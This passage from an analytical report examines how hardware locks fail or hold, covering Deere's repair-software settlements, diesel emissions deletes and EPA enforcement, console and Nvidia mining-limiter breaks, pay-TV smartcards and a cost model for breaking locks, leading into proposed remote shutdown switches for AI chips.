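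The order leaves Deere some leeway. Deere must charge "fair and reasonable" prices, but the order lists seven factors to weigh and sets no cap. Deere does not have to share a new tool until more than half of its dealers' locations have it. Owners had to wait until the end of 2026 to be able to reprogram a machine offline, which matters in fields without a good connection. For engines that Deere buys from one unnamed supplier, some functions also require that supplier's consent.

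### A broken lock and an opened one

These settlements gave owners access but left Deere's lock in place. The functions listed in the FTC's order begin with a check of the user's credentials and authority to work on that particular machine, so Deere can still refuse unauthorized users. A farmer with pirated software doesn't need anyone's approval, but Deere can try to shut that farmer out with its next update. It can't lawfully shut out a paying owner until the order expires.

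July 2026 therefore should not count as the date Deere's lock failed. But the order covers every owner of Deere farm equipment in the United States, so it probably matters more to ordinary farmers than anything hackers achieved. Better engineering would not have prevented the order, because the farmers' lawyers and the FTC put pressure on Deere, which controlled the lock and could satisfy them only by giving more people access.

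The operator of a disabled AI chip might similarly ask a court or a friendly government to make the chipmaker restore it. This would be difficult if the law required the off-switch, and a foreign government could compel only a company with people or assets within its reach. Deere was an easier target because it was an American company facing American farmers backed by several states.

Legally requiring a manufacturer to let owners open a lock can also make it easier for others to break. The order covers resetting electronic locks and immobilisers when a repair requires it. That function is for owners and mechanics in the United States, so the people who took the Melitopol machines could not lawfully use it, and Deere's check on each user should keep them out. But the dealers' software leaked when only dealers had it, and Deere must now offer equivalent functions to any American farmer or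 mechanic who pays.

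## Removal of pollution controls from diesel trucks

Deere's dealers controlled the restart after a derate, an automatic cut in engine power, but the derate came from pollution law, which applies to trucks as well as tractors. Many truck owners escaped derates with an emissions delete, which means removing or disabling the pollution controls and installing software that hides the change from the engine computer. By the end of 2019, they had done this to more than half a million American pickups.

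Truck makers built this lock because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required it, whereas Nvidia and Sony built theirs to protect their own sales. The main beneficiaries of the truck lock are the people who breathe the exhaust. If a government required an off-switch in AI chips, it would similarly be imposing a restriction that neither the chipmaker nor the operator profits from.

### How the engine computer enforces the controls

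Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back through the engine, which cools the combustion so that less nitrogen oxide forms. A particulate filter traps soot and periodically burns it off. Since 2010, nearly all new diesel trucks have also had a selective catalytic reduction system, which sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides on the surface of a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

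According to the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a modern diesel pickup with these controls emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s.

The driver gets no direct benefit from the fluid, so an owner with no other reason to buy it might stop. To prevent that, the engine computer uses sensors to monitor the fluid's level and quality and warns the driver when something is wrong. If the driver ignores the warning, the computer reduces the engine's power. The EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* lists the agency's requirements, which include a design that prevents owners from bypassing the fluid.

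Before August 2025, the derate could limit a truck to five miles per hour within four hours of a fault, according to EPA (2025), and could leave a tractor able only to idle. At that speed, a truck 20 miles from a repair shop would take four hours to get there.

Removing only the hardware would trigger the same derate, because the engine computer would detect that parts were missing. A delete therefore almost always needs software, which the trade calls a delete tune. The tune changes the program that reads the sensors, so even if the sensors still work, the truck runs normally without its controls and no warning light comes on.

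### Derates with a full tank

The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on fluid sensors acknowledges that a failed sensor can also trigger a derate when the tank has enough fluid and nothing is wrong with the truck's emissions. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across every brand and led to an industry-wide recall.

The urea quality sensor, which checks for diluted or contaminated fluid, caused the most trouble. Manufacturers could have relied on sensors that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust instead. Pickup Truck Talk's *Trump EPA Removes Diesel DEF Quality Sensor to Save Farmers, Truckers $13B* explains that nearly all of them preferred the quality sensor because it detects bad fluid quickly and directly, whereas an exhaust sensor can only infer the problem afterwards from the truck's emissions. But the engine makers' own association now ranks quality sensors among the parts of the system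 that fail most often. Those failures stopped many people who hadn't tampered with anything.

Nobody has published how many derates were false. In February 2026 the EPA demanded data from the 14 largest manufacturers, and 11 had replied by late March. Based on a preliminary review, the EPA's *Trump Administration Announces Latest Action to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) System* (2026) called sensor failures a "significant source" of warranty claims and derates, but gave no rate. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, described derates with a full DEF tank as a common complaint among trucking companies. The president of an association of 150,000 small-business truckers spoke of drivers having to park their trucks "simply because of a false alarm", according to Truckers News' *EPA Administrator Zeldin announces diesel exhaust fluid changes*.

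The US Small Business Administration estimated that replacing the quality sensors would save $13.79 billion a year: about $6.7 billion for operators of light trucks, $2.7 billion for heavy trucks and $4.39 billion for farm vehicles. Seven months earlier, it had estimated that a much gentler derate schedule would save family farms $727 million a year. It is odd that replacing one sensor would save farms six times as much, especially once the worst derates were being phased out, though the later figure may include the cost of the failed sensors themselves. Both estimates also came from an administration that was promoting the changes, so some caution is warranted.

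### What an owner gains from a delete

According to the EPA study, some owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, while others want better fuel economy, more power or a customised truck. The study does not report how many owners fall into each group.

The fluid itself is cheap. Environmental groups put its price at $3.50 a gallon in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), and a gallon treats the exhaust from about 50 gallons of diesel. A pickup that burns 1,000 gallons of diesel a year would need about $70 worth of fluid, and a long-haul truck that burns 15,000 gallons would need about $1,050 worth.

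Fuel savings could be larger. If a delete cut fuel use by 5% and diesel cost $4 a gallon (both numbers are illustrative), the pickup's owner would save $200 a year and the long-haul truck's owner $3,000. The pickup's owner would need years to recover the price of an expensive delete from fuel and fluid savings alone, so extra power or freedom from breakdowns would have to justify the rest of the price. A trucking company has a stronger financial case, since it saves more on fuel and a breakdown also means a tow and a late delivery.

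The cost of repairs is harder to assess because it depends on which part has failed. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* reports that deleting the exhaust recirculation system can cost more than replacing it. An owner with one broken part might therefore save money by repairing it, unless they expected it to keep failing.

A private owner who removed the pollution controls from one pickup faced little legal risk from the federal government. In 2020 the law allowed civil penalties of up to $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a truck, and ten times that for a manufacturer or dealer. But the EPA aimed its cases at companies that made or sold products for removing the controls, workshops that routinely installed them, and commercial fleets.

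### Counting the deleted trucks

The EPA published its study in November 2020 to give state regulators some idea of the scale of the problem. Its staff used evidence from about five years of civil investigations, including company sales records, inspections and interviews. They counted only deletes made after 2009 and before 2020 on diesel pickups weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds fully loaded, a class that includes the Ford F-250 and F-350.

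They counted tunes rather than trucks, but sellers generally tied each tune to one vehicle, often by asking for its identification number, so each sale should correspond to one truck with its pollution controls removed. The sellers had locked their own product, as modchip makers did, to stop customers from using it on a second truck.

The EPA knew of 57 product lines for removing pollution controls. Manufacturers had supplied sales figures for 18 of them. For another 27, the EPA had only distributors' records, which covered part of the sales, so it estimated the rest. It assumed the records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other distributors offered it. If the records showed 300 sales and the assumed share was 75%, the EPA counted 400 trucks. With an assumed share of 25%, it would have counted 1,200.

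This method gave a total of 557,478 trucks with their pollution controls removed. Investigators had confirmed 352,109 of them, and the adjustment added the other 37%. The table shows which controls the owners had removed.

| Controls the truck was built with | Model years | Deleted trucks | Excess nitrogen oxides (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and a simple catalyst | 2003 to 2006 | 72,904 | 16,770 |
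| The same, plus a soot filter | 2008 to 2010 | 129,555 | 65,114 |
| The same, plus a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides without fluid | 2007 to 2012 | 150,954 | 159,001 |
| Recirculation, simple catalyst, soot filter and fluid-based catalyst | 2010 onwards | 204,066 | 329,539 |

The last column covers all the driving each truck would do after its delete, and totals about 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, or roughly one ton per truck. The EPA also estimated more than 5,000 tons of extra soot and other particles. It tested trucks with and without their controls and found that a full delete raised nitrogen oxides by a factor of 30 to 300. For vehicles it had not tested, it used the much lower figures manufacturers had certified for older engines, so the total is probably too low.

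The trucks with their pollution controls removed equalled about 15% of the 3.8 million pickups of this class, model year 2003 or later, that were on American roads in 2016. The confirmed trucks alone equalled 9%. Both percentages are approximate because the EPA compared removals over ten years with registrations from a single year. Some trucks altered early in that period would have been scrapped by 2016, and the newest had not yet been built.

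The EPA calculated that the deleted trucks, about 15% of the class, would emit as much nitrogen oxide as more than nine million intact ones. About 3.2 million pickups were not known to have been deleted, so the deleted trucks would account for about three quarters of the class's nitrogen oxide. This share is a rough estimate, since older trucks pollute more even with their controls in place. But it shows that a lock can hold on most units and still fail at its purpose if the rest do enough damage.

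### Why the count is a floor

The EPA reported only what its investigators had found and warned that this was not an estimate of how common tampering was nationwide. It left out 12 of the 57 product lines because it had no sales data for them. It also left out trucks whose owners had installed a tune but kept the pollution-control hardware, although its tests showed that such a tune could triple nitrogen oxide emissions. The study did not cover larger trucks, lighter pickups or farm machines, and it missed sellers that the agency had never discovered. Some businesses operated so secretively that their records did not reflect what they sold.

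The EPA Office of Inspector General's interview *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* gives a much higher figure. Gerhart, an analyst at the office, said that no one really knew how widespread the problem was, but that the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks. That estimate came from one member of the EPA's enforcement staff and adds other types of truck, partial tampering and undiscovered sellers to the 15%. The person may well have had good information, but without a published method the 40% is an informed guess. The confirmed count of 352,109 is the more reliable lower limit, provided that buyers installed nearly all the tunes they paid for.

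The EPA also used more than 150,000 invoices from 18 of its cases to estimate where the trucks were. Customers lived in all 50 states and about 83% of counties. Deleted trucks equalled 25.6% of the pickups built with controls in North Dakota, but 2.7% in California. California has its own emissions regulator and certifies aftermarket parts separately, so the gap suggests that state rules can keep the rate down even when the same products are sold nationwide. But sellers may also have been reluctant to ship to California, in which case their invoices would be a poor guide to how many trucks there had their controls removed.

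### A small number of sellers

Only 28 companies made all the tunes in the EPA's count, which covered an average of about 20,000 trucks per company. Other firms made the pipes that replaced the filters and catalysts, online dealers sold the parts, and workshops fitted them. The tune was a packaged tool, in the sense used for consoles. Its makers had worked out the engine computer once for every truck of the same type, so owners didn't need to understand it.

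This made the tune makers an obvious target. A single settlement could take a product with tens of thousands of buyers off the market, whereas pursuing owners would have meant finding their trucks one at a time. The EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 civil cases from fiscal years 2020 to 2023, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison.

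Two 2023 cases ended in penalties well above the average. Flo~Pro Performance Exhaust and Thunder Diesel & Performance Company settled a civil case by agreeing to stop selling defeat devices and pay $1.6 million. Sinister Diesel, a parts manufacturer in California, agreed to pay $1 million after pleading guilty to conspiracy and to making and selling the devices.

The penalties totaled far less than the legal maximum. In 2020 the EPA wrote that it had recently resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million defeat devices of all kinds. At the maximum of $4,819 per device, a million devices could have cost their sellers $4.8 billion. Few of these firms could have paid close to their share, so this does not prove that the EPA was lenient. But the average civil penalty of about $323,000 may have looked affordable to a company with thousands of customers. Vanessa Waldref, a former federal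 prosecutor, argued that fines alone risk becoming "just the cost of doing business", according to The Independent's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls* (2026).

No one knows whether enforcement reduced the removal of pollution controls. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had set no measure that could show this. When the office asked for signs of success, the official then leading the campaign said that defeat devices had become harder to find through search engines. Sellers may have lost customers as a result, or they may have moved to places where investigators were less likely to look.

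The campaign also did little about trucks whose owners had already removed the pollution controls. The federal agency can't stop people from driving these trucks. Some states can, but others told the watchdog that they lacked the legal authority or the data to do so.

Manufacturers sometimes worked against the regulator too. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty after installing software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. A console maker is unlikely to sabotage the lock that protects its game sales, but Volkswagen had an incentive to cheat because it had to satisfy a regulator while selling cars to people who gained nothing from cleaner exhaust.

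### Looser derates

The EPA had begun to soften the derate before 2025. After users complained, it completed rules under President Biden that required new road trucks from model year 2027 onward to avoid sudden and severe power loss. In August 2025, the Trump administration issued guidance urging manufacturers to rewrite the software in existing vehicles for the same purpose. The table compares the old and new schedules.

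| Vehicle | Before | First loss of power | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 5 mph after 4 hours | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| Heavy-duty pickups and light vehicles | 5 mph after 4 hours | None | 45 mph after 4,200 miles or 80 hours |
| Farm and other off-road machines | Idling only after 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours | 50% less torque after 100 hours |

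(The EPA's original announcement gave 100 hours for the first step on heavy trucks. Its later figure of 10 hours fits the distance of 650 miles.)

The law does not let the EPA order changes to vehicles already in use, so manufacturers could choose whether to follow the guidance. By July 2026 they had made the new software available for over a million engines, according to EPA (2026). In March the agency had also told manufacturers they could drop the quality sensor and monitor nitrogen oxides instead, on both new and existing trucks.

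In July 2026 the EPA went much further with its *Proposed Rule* (2026), which would end derates for fluid problems on new road and off-road engines and replace them with lights and sounds. The agency also asked for comments on letting manufacturers make the same change to vehicles already on the road. Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the existing derates could continue through model year 2028. Manufacturers could also keep some derates to protect the engine, since the head of their association has testified that completely removing the fluid from the system could cause catastrophic equipment failures.

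If the proposal takes effect, owners of new trucks will no longer need to remove the pollution controls to save on diesel exhaust fluid. They can let the fluid tank run dry and put up with the warnings.

The EPA said that its proposal would keep almost 90% of the reductions in nitrogen oxides expected from the Biden-era rule. Environmental groups replied that the agency had not tried to estimate what would happen once owners could ignore an empty tank of diesel exhaust fluid. They wrote that a truck's emissions could rise as much as a hundredfold without the fluid. They calculated in NRDC's submission that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without it, the extra pollution between 2027 and 2055 would total 2.4 to 4.3 million tons and cause 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths. At 20%, the pollution would be about ten times greater.

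Those percentages are assumptions, not forecasts, and the groups opposed the proposal. Still, 2% is hardly extreme, since owners of heavier pickups had already removed the pollution controls from at least 9% of them, illegally and at some expense. The proposal was not yet final in mid-November 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

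### The end of criminal prosecutions

While the EPA loosened the lock, the Justice Department stopped treating its removal as a crime. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over such tampering and bring no more. CBS News, which saw his memo, reported that it could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement told staff to stop investigating tampering as a crime.

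The department said publicly that it was using its resources efficiently and "avoiding overcriminalization", according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*. The legal reasoning came from an appeal by Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner whom a jury had convicted of tampering. Her lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act makes it a crime to interfere with monitoring equipment only if the law requires people to maintain it, and that a truck's diagnostic software does not qualify. EPA lawyers disagreed, writing in an internal memo that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not only when new. The appeal court had not ruled when Blanche issued his order.

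The decision also helped firms that had already pleaded guilty or lost at trial. In March 2026, Rudy's Performance Parts, a large aftermarket company, was released early from probation and from paying the rest of its criminal fines, according to its lawyers at Sidley (2026). Mackenzie Spurlock, an Alaskan mechanic who had pleaded guilty the year before, kept his criminal record. Investigators found that customers had paid him to remove the controls from at least 20 vehicles, so his $32,000 fine came to at most $1,600 per vehicle.

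Removing the controls remains illegal, and the government can still seek civil penalties. A presidential memorandum of 29 June 2026, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. Read literally, this does not cover someone who has removed the controls for good. States can also act on their own, and the law firm Van Ness Feldman expects some to increase inspections as federal interest declines.

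### False alarms or savings?

Truckers' groups and the Trump administration argue that badly designed emissions controls stranded honest owners, and that many removed the controls because they could not trust them. Spurlock said that emissions systems often failed in the Alaskan winter and left drivers stranded, which is a much stronger reason to remove them than saving $70 on fluid. Earlier administrations accepted part of this argument. Van Ness Feldman notes that the EPA had lengthened warranties partly because it expected owners to be tempted to tamper with broken emissions systems.

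The EPA's count suggests that false fluid alarms were not the main reason pickup owners removed pollution controls. About 353,000 of the deleted trucks, or 63%, had no fluid-based catalyst and therefore no fluid sensor that could fail. Their owners may have had trouble with filters or recirculation systems, which also break down and need maintenance, but not with the derates that the government has been relaxing over the past year.

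The age of the trucks also suggests that owners were more often seeking performance than desperate to avoid repairs. About half the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners removed the pollution controls, although the EPA estimated ages only roughly, from the average model year of the trucks that each tune fitted. Many owners of trucks that young would still have had a warranty to pay for repairs. Some may have had repeated early breakdowns, and a warranty does not compensate a builder for a lost day's work.

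Cold weather does not explain much of the pattern either. Alaska's rate was 18%, above the national figure of about 15%, but Alabama's was 19%. South Dakota has winters much like North Dakota's, but its rate was 12%, less than half of North Dakota's.

This evidence does not settle the question for long-haul trucks and farm machinery, which the EPA did not count. Their operators lose the most from a false alarm and also save the most on fuel, so both explanations are stronger there. If false alarms were the main motive, sales of delete tunes should have fallen as the new software, with its softer derates, spread. But the Justice Department ended criminal prosecutions only five months after the EPA's guidance. That made selling tunes less risky, so a change in sales would now be hard to interpret.

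False alarms had a clearer effect on politics. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said he had heard complaints about the fluid system in all 50 states. Officials are more sympathetic to farmers whose tractors shut down despite a full fluid tank than to people who want more horsepower. Those farmers have a reason to oppose the lock even if they would never break the law to remove it. An off-switch that disabled AI chips by mistake would give law-abiding operators the same grievance, and they could complain to the government that had required the switch.

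## What decided how long each lock lasted

Nvidia's first mining limit lasted 19 days, and the Xbox One's lock lasted more than twelve years. The table compares them with the other cases. "Unknown" means nobody has published a reliable figure.

| Lock | Motive for breaking it | Time to first break | Time to packaged tool | Fleet share | How it broke | What ended the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
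| Nvidia's mining limit | Daily income from mining | Version 1: 19 days. Version 2: about 3 months (partial), nearly a year (full) | Same as first break | Unknown | Nvidia's own driver, then mining programs | Ethereum stopped using mining |
| Other consoles | Copied games, homebrew | 1 month (Wii) to 3 years 9 months (PlayStation 3) | PlayStation 3: same as first break. Others: mostly unknown | Wii: at least 1.4%. Others: mostly unknown | Modchips, software flaws, exposed keys, fault injection | Newer consoles replaced most of them |
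| Xbox One | Copied games, homebrew | 12 years 4 months (full control) | None known | Unknown, probably near zero | Fault injection | Newer consoles had largely replaced it before the break |
| Deere's repair software | Faster and cheaper repairs | Unknown | Unknown, but on sale by about 2017 | Unknown | Leaked dealer software | Settlements in 2026 promised owners access |
| Diesel pollution controls | Fuel savings, power, fewer breakdowns | Unknown | Unknown | At least 9% of heavier pickups, probably 15% or more | Altered engine software | Not over, but the government has loosened the lock |

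### When a break pays

Defeating a lock pays when

*N* × *v* × *T* > *D* + *N* × (*c* + *p* × *L*)

The left side is the gain from the unlocked units, and the right side is the cost of unlocking them.

*N* is the number of units. A hobbyist with two graphics cards and a farm with 1,000 faced the same mining limit, but the farm could spread the cost of breaking it over 500 times as many cards. *v* is the daily gain from each unlocked unit, which was $2.28 for a miner with an RTX 3060 in March 2021. *T* is the number of days the operator can keep using the unlocked unit. For miners, that period ended with Ethereum's Merge, whereas a pickup may run for many years after its owner disables its emissions controls.

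*D* is the cost of developing the break (*F* in the earlier, simpler formula). Few console hackers have published what they spent, but there is a figure for pay television. *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), reports that a Canadian company charged the British pirate Chris Cary $105,000 to reverse-engineer the broadcaster Sky's smartcard.

The cost of applying the break to each unit is *c*. Microsoft wanted it to exceed $600 on the Xbox One, but it was close to zero for a miner who could download a program. The last term is *p*, the chance that the authorities catch the operator, times the penalty *L*. If a pickup owner had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of paying the maximum $4,819, the expected penalty was less than $5.

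A full unlock used for 180 days at the March 2021 payout would have earned a farm an extra $410 per RTX 3060. If developing the unlock cost $105,000, as much as Cary's card, and applying it took $30 of labour per card with no legal risk, a farm with 1,000 cards would have spent $135,000 to gain $410,000. A farm with 100 cards would have spent $108,000 to gain $41,000. A farm would have needed about 276 cards to break even. Once somebody else had paid for the development and given the program away, even a farm with one card would have profited, because its only cost would have been the $30 of labour.

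Moving the unit costs to the left gives *N* × (*vT* − *c* − *pL*) > *D*. If the part in brackets is negative, breaking the lock loses money however many units the operator has. A manufacturer can therefore defend a lock against operators of every size by making each unit cost more to unlock than the unlocking is worth.

Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out a similar condition for thieves who exploit one flaw in a product that many organisations use. In their model, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. If a theft brings in $1,000 on average and carries a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine, the expected profit is $800. If each theft has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw lasts for 20 thefts on average and is worth $16,000. Doubling the chance of exposure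 halves its value to $8,000.

The chance of a repair affects *T* in the condition for hardware locks. Repair is a weaker defence for these locks than against theft, because a thief's victims want the repair, while a miner or truck owner can refuse it. Schechter and Smith also warned organisations against comparing the cost of a break only with their own potential losses, since a thief would add up the gains from all the organisations.

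Their model assumes that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, and it excludes adversaries such as terrorists, who may accept a loss. Gaasedelen and Sick Codes did not need a profit either, so someone may break a lock even when doing so is unprofitable. No one knows *D* in advance. If an attempt costs $1 million and has a one in four chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying should expect to spend $4 million.

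### Four possible causes

Four things might explain why some locks outlasted others: the quality of the engineering, a permitted outlet for harmless uses, the value of what the lock forbade, and the work needed to break each unit. The Xbox One does little to show which of these mattered, because all four helped its lock last. It had strong defences and a developer mode for hobbyists, pirates could copy most of its games on a PC instead, and the eventual break needs physical work on every console. Comparisons in which most of these factors stayed the same are more useful.

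Comparing versions 1 and 2 of Nvidia's limiter comes close to a fair test of how much engineering mattered, because the same miners wanted full speed from both. Version 1 failed within weeks because of a careless release, while version 2 kept miners from reaching full speed for nearly a year.

In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson recalls writing in 2001 that no technology he knew of could protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007, when he made his million-dollar estimate, banks and pay-television companies had improved the cards. In 2019 he thought attackers were catching up, and suspected that the cost of cloning a card would fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands. These are one expert's judgements. Pirates and thieves had good reasons to attack smartcards throughout this period, so most of the change probably came from better cards and better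 attack equipment.

A chip's physical defences are fixed when it leaves the factory, but attackers' equipment keeps improving. In 2001 Anderson advised the chipmaker Actel on a design with defences against the attacks then known. About eight years later his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov extracted the chip's secret keys by a newer method, using equipment sold to amateur astronomers. *D* can therefore fall sharply during a product's life.

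Engineering does not fully explain how long each lock lasted, as the GameCube and the Wii show. The tractor and diesel cases are hard to judge because nobody knows when those locks were first broken.

The quality of a lock also depends on who loses money when it fails. Smartcard executives told Anderson that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious security. By mid-1995 Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Truck makers lost no comparable revenue when owners removed pollution controls.

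The PlayStation 3 is the best test of whether giving owners a permitted way to run their own software delays attacks on a lock. In December 2008, before anyone had publicly broken the console, grammerjack (2008), in *Tech Talk on Wii security model (and breaking it)*, judged its security somewhat weaker than the Xbox 360's and thought the official Linux option had kept skilled programmers from attacking it. That opinion deserves some weight because grammerjack gave it before Sony dropped Linux from new consoles and a working break followed within a year.

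DVDs seem to fit this pattern as well, although their lock was so weak that it would probably have failed soon even if Linux users had been able to play their discs. The film industry required makers of player software to disguise their code, which open-source Linux programs could not do. Linux users had to break the lock or switch to Windows, and a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, wrote a program that unlocked the discs. The lock's designers had worked in a rush, and *Copyright and DRM* puts the effective length of the keys at 16 bits, which left only 65,536 possibilities.

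The PlayStation 2 does not fit this pattern, because pirates broke its lock even though Sony supported Linux on it. A manufacturer can also offer an outlet only if there is a harmless use it can permit. Nvidia could not let miners mine at full speed without giving up its restriction, and the EPA could not let truck owners drive without pollution controls for the same reason. Deere had more room to compromise, but the tool it sold to farmers did not include reprogramming.

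Kuhn argued in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that how long a lock lasts depends on how much money pirates can make by breaking it. He said they will reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance to make a million dollars from it. Version 2 of Nvidia's limiter lasted longer than that rule predicts. At an extra $2.28 a day per card, 5,000 unlocked cards would have earned an additional million dollars in about three months, yet the full unlock took nearly a year. Console owners presumably valued free games about as much on the Wii as on the PlayStation 3, but those locks fell years apart.

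The value of getting past a lock explains how many people use a break once it exists better than it explains how long the lock lasts. A farmer may gain thousands of dollars a day from getting past Deere's lock, but only on the few days when a combine has failed during harvest. A truck owner gains much less each day, but gains it for years.

The work needed on each unit also matters at this stage, as Deere's lock shows most clearly. Almost no farmers altered circuit boards as Sick Codes had, but people built businesses selling copies of the dealer software. The Xbox One break is also impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

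Diesel trucks look like an exception, because owners did deletes on more than half a million pickups even though the job usually took work on the hardware. Owners could recover the cost over years of driving, so even substantial labour on each truck could be worthwhile.

On this evidence, engineering was the biggest factor in when a lock was first broken, while the number of units unlocked depended mainly on whether the gain from unlocking each one justified the work. Permitting Linux probably delayed the breaking of Sony's lock.

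### Locks that held despite a strong motive

Bank security modules guard the keys that protect customers' PINs, so criminals have a reason to attack them. Anderson's group never got through the hardware of one such module, the IBM 4758. He describes a membrane around its electronics with four overlapping zigzag circuits. IBM set the membrane in a chemically similar material so that someone cutting into it would struggle to find the circuits.

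The module erases its keys if it detects a break-in, and a battery keeps the detection running when the module is unplugged. The battery matters because, according to Anderson, getting through the protective mesh on an unpowered chip is straightforward with the right equipment. But alarms like these can also go off by mistake. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen can't travel by ordinary freight. Some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead.

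Unlike a console owner, a bank guards its module and wants it to stay locked. But the researchers failed even though they could attack the module with no guard present, so their failure is still good evidence about the hardware, although a government laboratory might have done better.

Rival manufacturers had a commercial motive to break Sony's lock on PlayStation 2 accessories, and unlimited access to the product. *Tamper Resistance* reports that they still needed several years and millions of dollars to get past the lock, which required the accessory to answer a challenge from the console. Sony kept this exchange simple, which left few flaws to find, and randomised it so that attackers learned nothing by repeating it.

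Pay-television companies faced hostile customers on a larger scale, and Anderson pointed out in a talk that those customers had the master key at home. In the mid-1990s, pirates sold clones of each new card within months. The operators could not keep issuing new cards, which cost them several dollars per subscriber when most subscriptions were under $20 a month.

Pay-TV operators learned to plan for recovery from piracy. Kuhn proposed giving each card ten keys, one from each of ten groups of 30. If pirates opened 20 cards, they would learn about 49% of the keys in each group. A genuine card would need replacing only if the pirates had learned all ten of its keys. The chance of that is 0.49<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.08%, so an operator with ten million subscribers would have to replace about 8,000 cards.

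DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, could reprogram its cards remotely. One night in January 2001, it disabled thousands of hacked cards using code it had planted the year before. The Register (2001) reported that this followed four years of conflict over that type of card. DirecTV also replaced the cards themselves, and according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, it later began mailing out its fourth generation since 1994 and planned to distribute more than 15 million cards in six months. At an assumed $5 each, 15 million cards would cost $75 million.

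Later cards were much harder to clone. Their chips contained secret encryption circuits that only a handful of laboratories could reverse-engineer, and the industry gave many of those laboratories consulting work or sponsorship. The industry also pursued the leading pirates. When the British authorities declined to prosecute Cary, Sky prosecuted him itself, and after he fled an open prison its detectives found him in New Zealand. Anderson attributes much of the fall in losses to legal action, so the better chips explain only part of it.

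Pirates then got around the card by sharing its keys over the internet. A genuine card produces a new key every few seconds, and on the systems pirates exploited, every card tuned to the same channel produced the same key, so one subscriber could supply many viewers. The Conversation reported that tens or hundreds of people might share a subscription this way. An opinion piece in the trade magazine BroadcastPro ME called key sharing the largest remaining form of piracy and said that card suppliers had known about it as early as 1988. Anderson's group had similarly extracted keys from the IBM 4758 through its banking software. An off-switch on an AI chip could also fail this way, without anyone opening the chip.

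### What a handful of cases can show

Most of the best-dated breaks in the table are ones that somebody wanted to publicise. Console hackers, for example, present their work at conferences. People who sell delete tunes or pirated tractor software need customers but have no reason to announce a first break, which may be why nobody has dated theirs.

A lock looks stronger than it was when people break it and keep the break secret. fail0verflow wrote that the flaw in the Switch's processor was so obvious that several people had found it independently by the time the group published. A commenter under Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* alleged that one of the first Xbox breaks had circulated among pirates for some time before it was publicly released as a way to run Linux. If that is true, Steil's figure of four months for the Xbox may be too long.

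Forgotten successes have the opposite effect. Suppose that out of 100 locks, 80 hold and 20 fail. If writers cover all the failures but only two of the successes, readers will see 20 failures in 22 cases and conclude that 91% of locks fail, when the true figure is 20%. Nobody knows the real proportions. Steil's claim that hackers eventually get into every popular locked system has a related weakness, because popularity helps attract hackers. Many less popular products may have kept their locks because few people tried to break them.

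Nobody can calculate how far these biases cancel out. Secrecy is the greater concern for AI chips, because a developer that disabled an off-switch would want to hide it.

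## Proposed shutdown locks for AI chips

Researchers have published several designs for an off-switch on AI chips, but no chip on sale is known to have one. Lawmakers have concentrated on a milder measure, a bill meant to reveal whether exported chips have been diverted. The US Congress was close to passing it in early December 2026. The bill would not require anyone to be able to shut the chips down.

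### Why anyone wants to stop a chip from a distance

Most of the lawmakers involved want to prevent smuggling. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but sellers often can't tell where a chip goes after it leaves the country. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, wanted to keep the chips out of China permanently.

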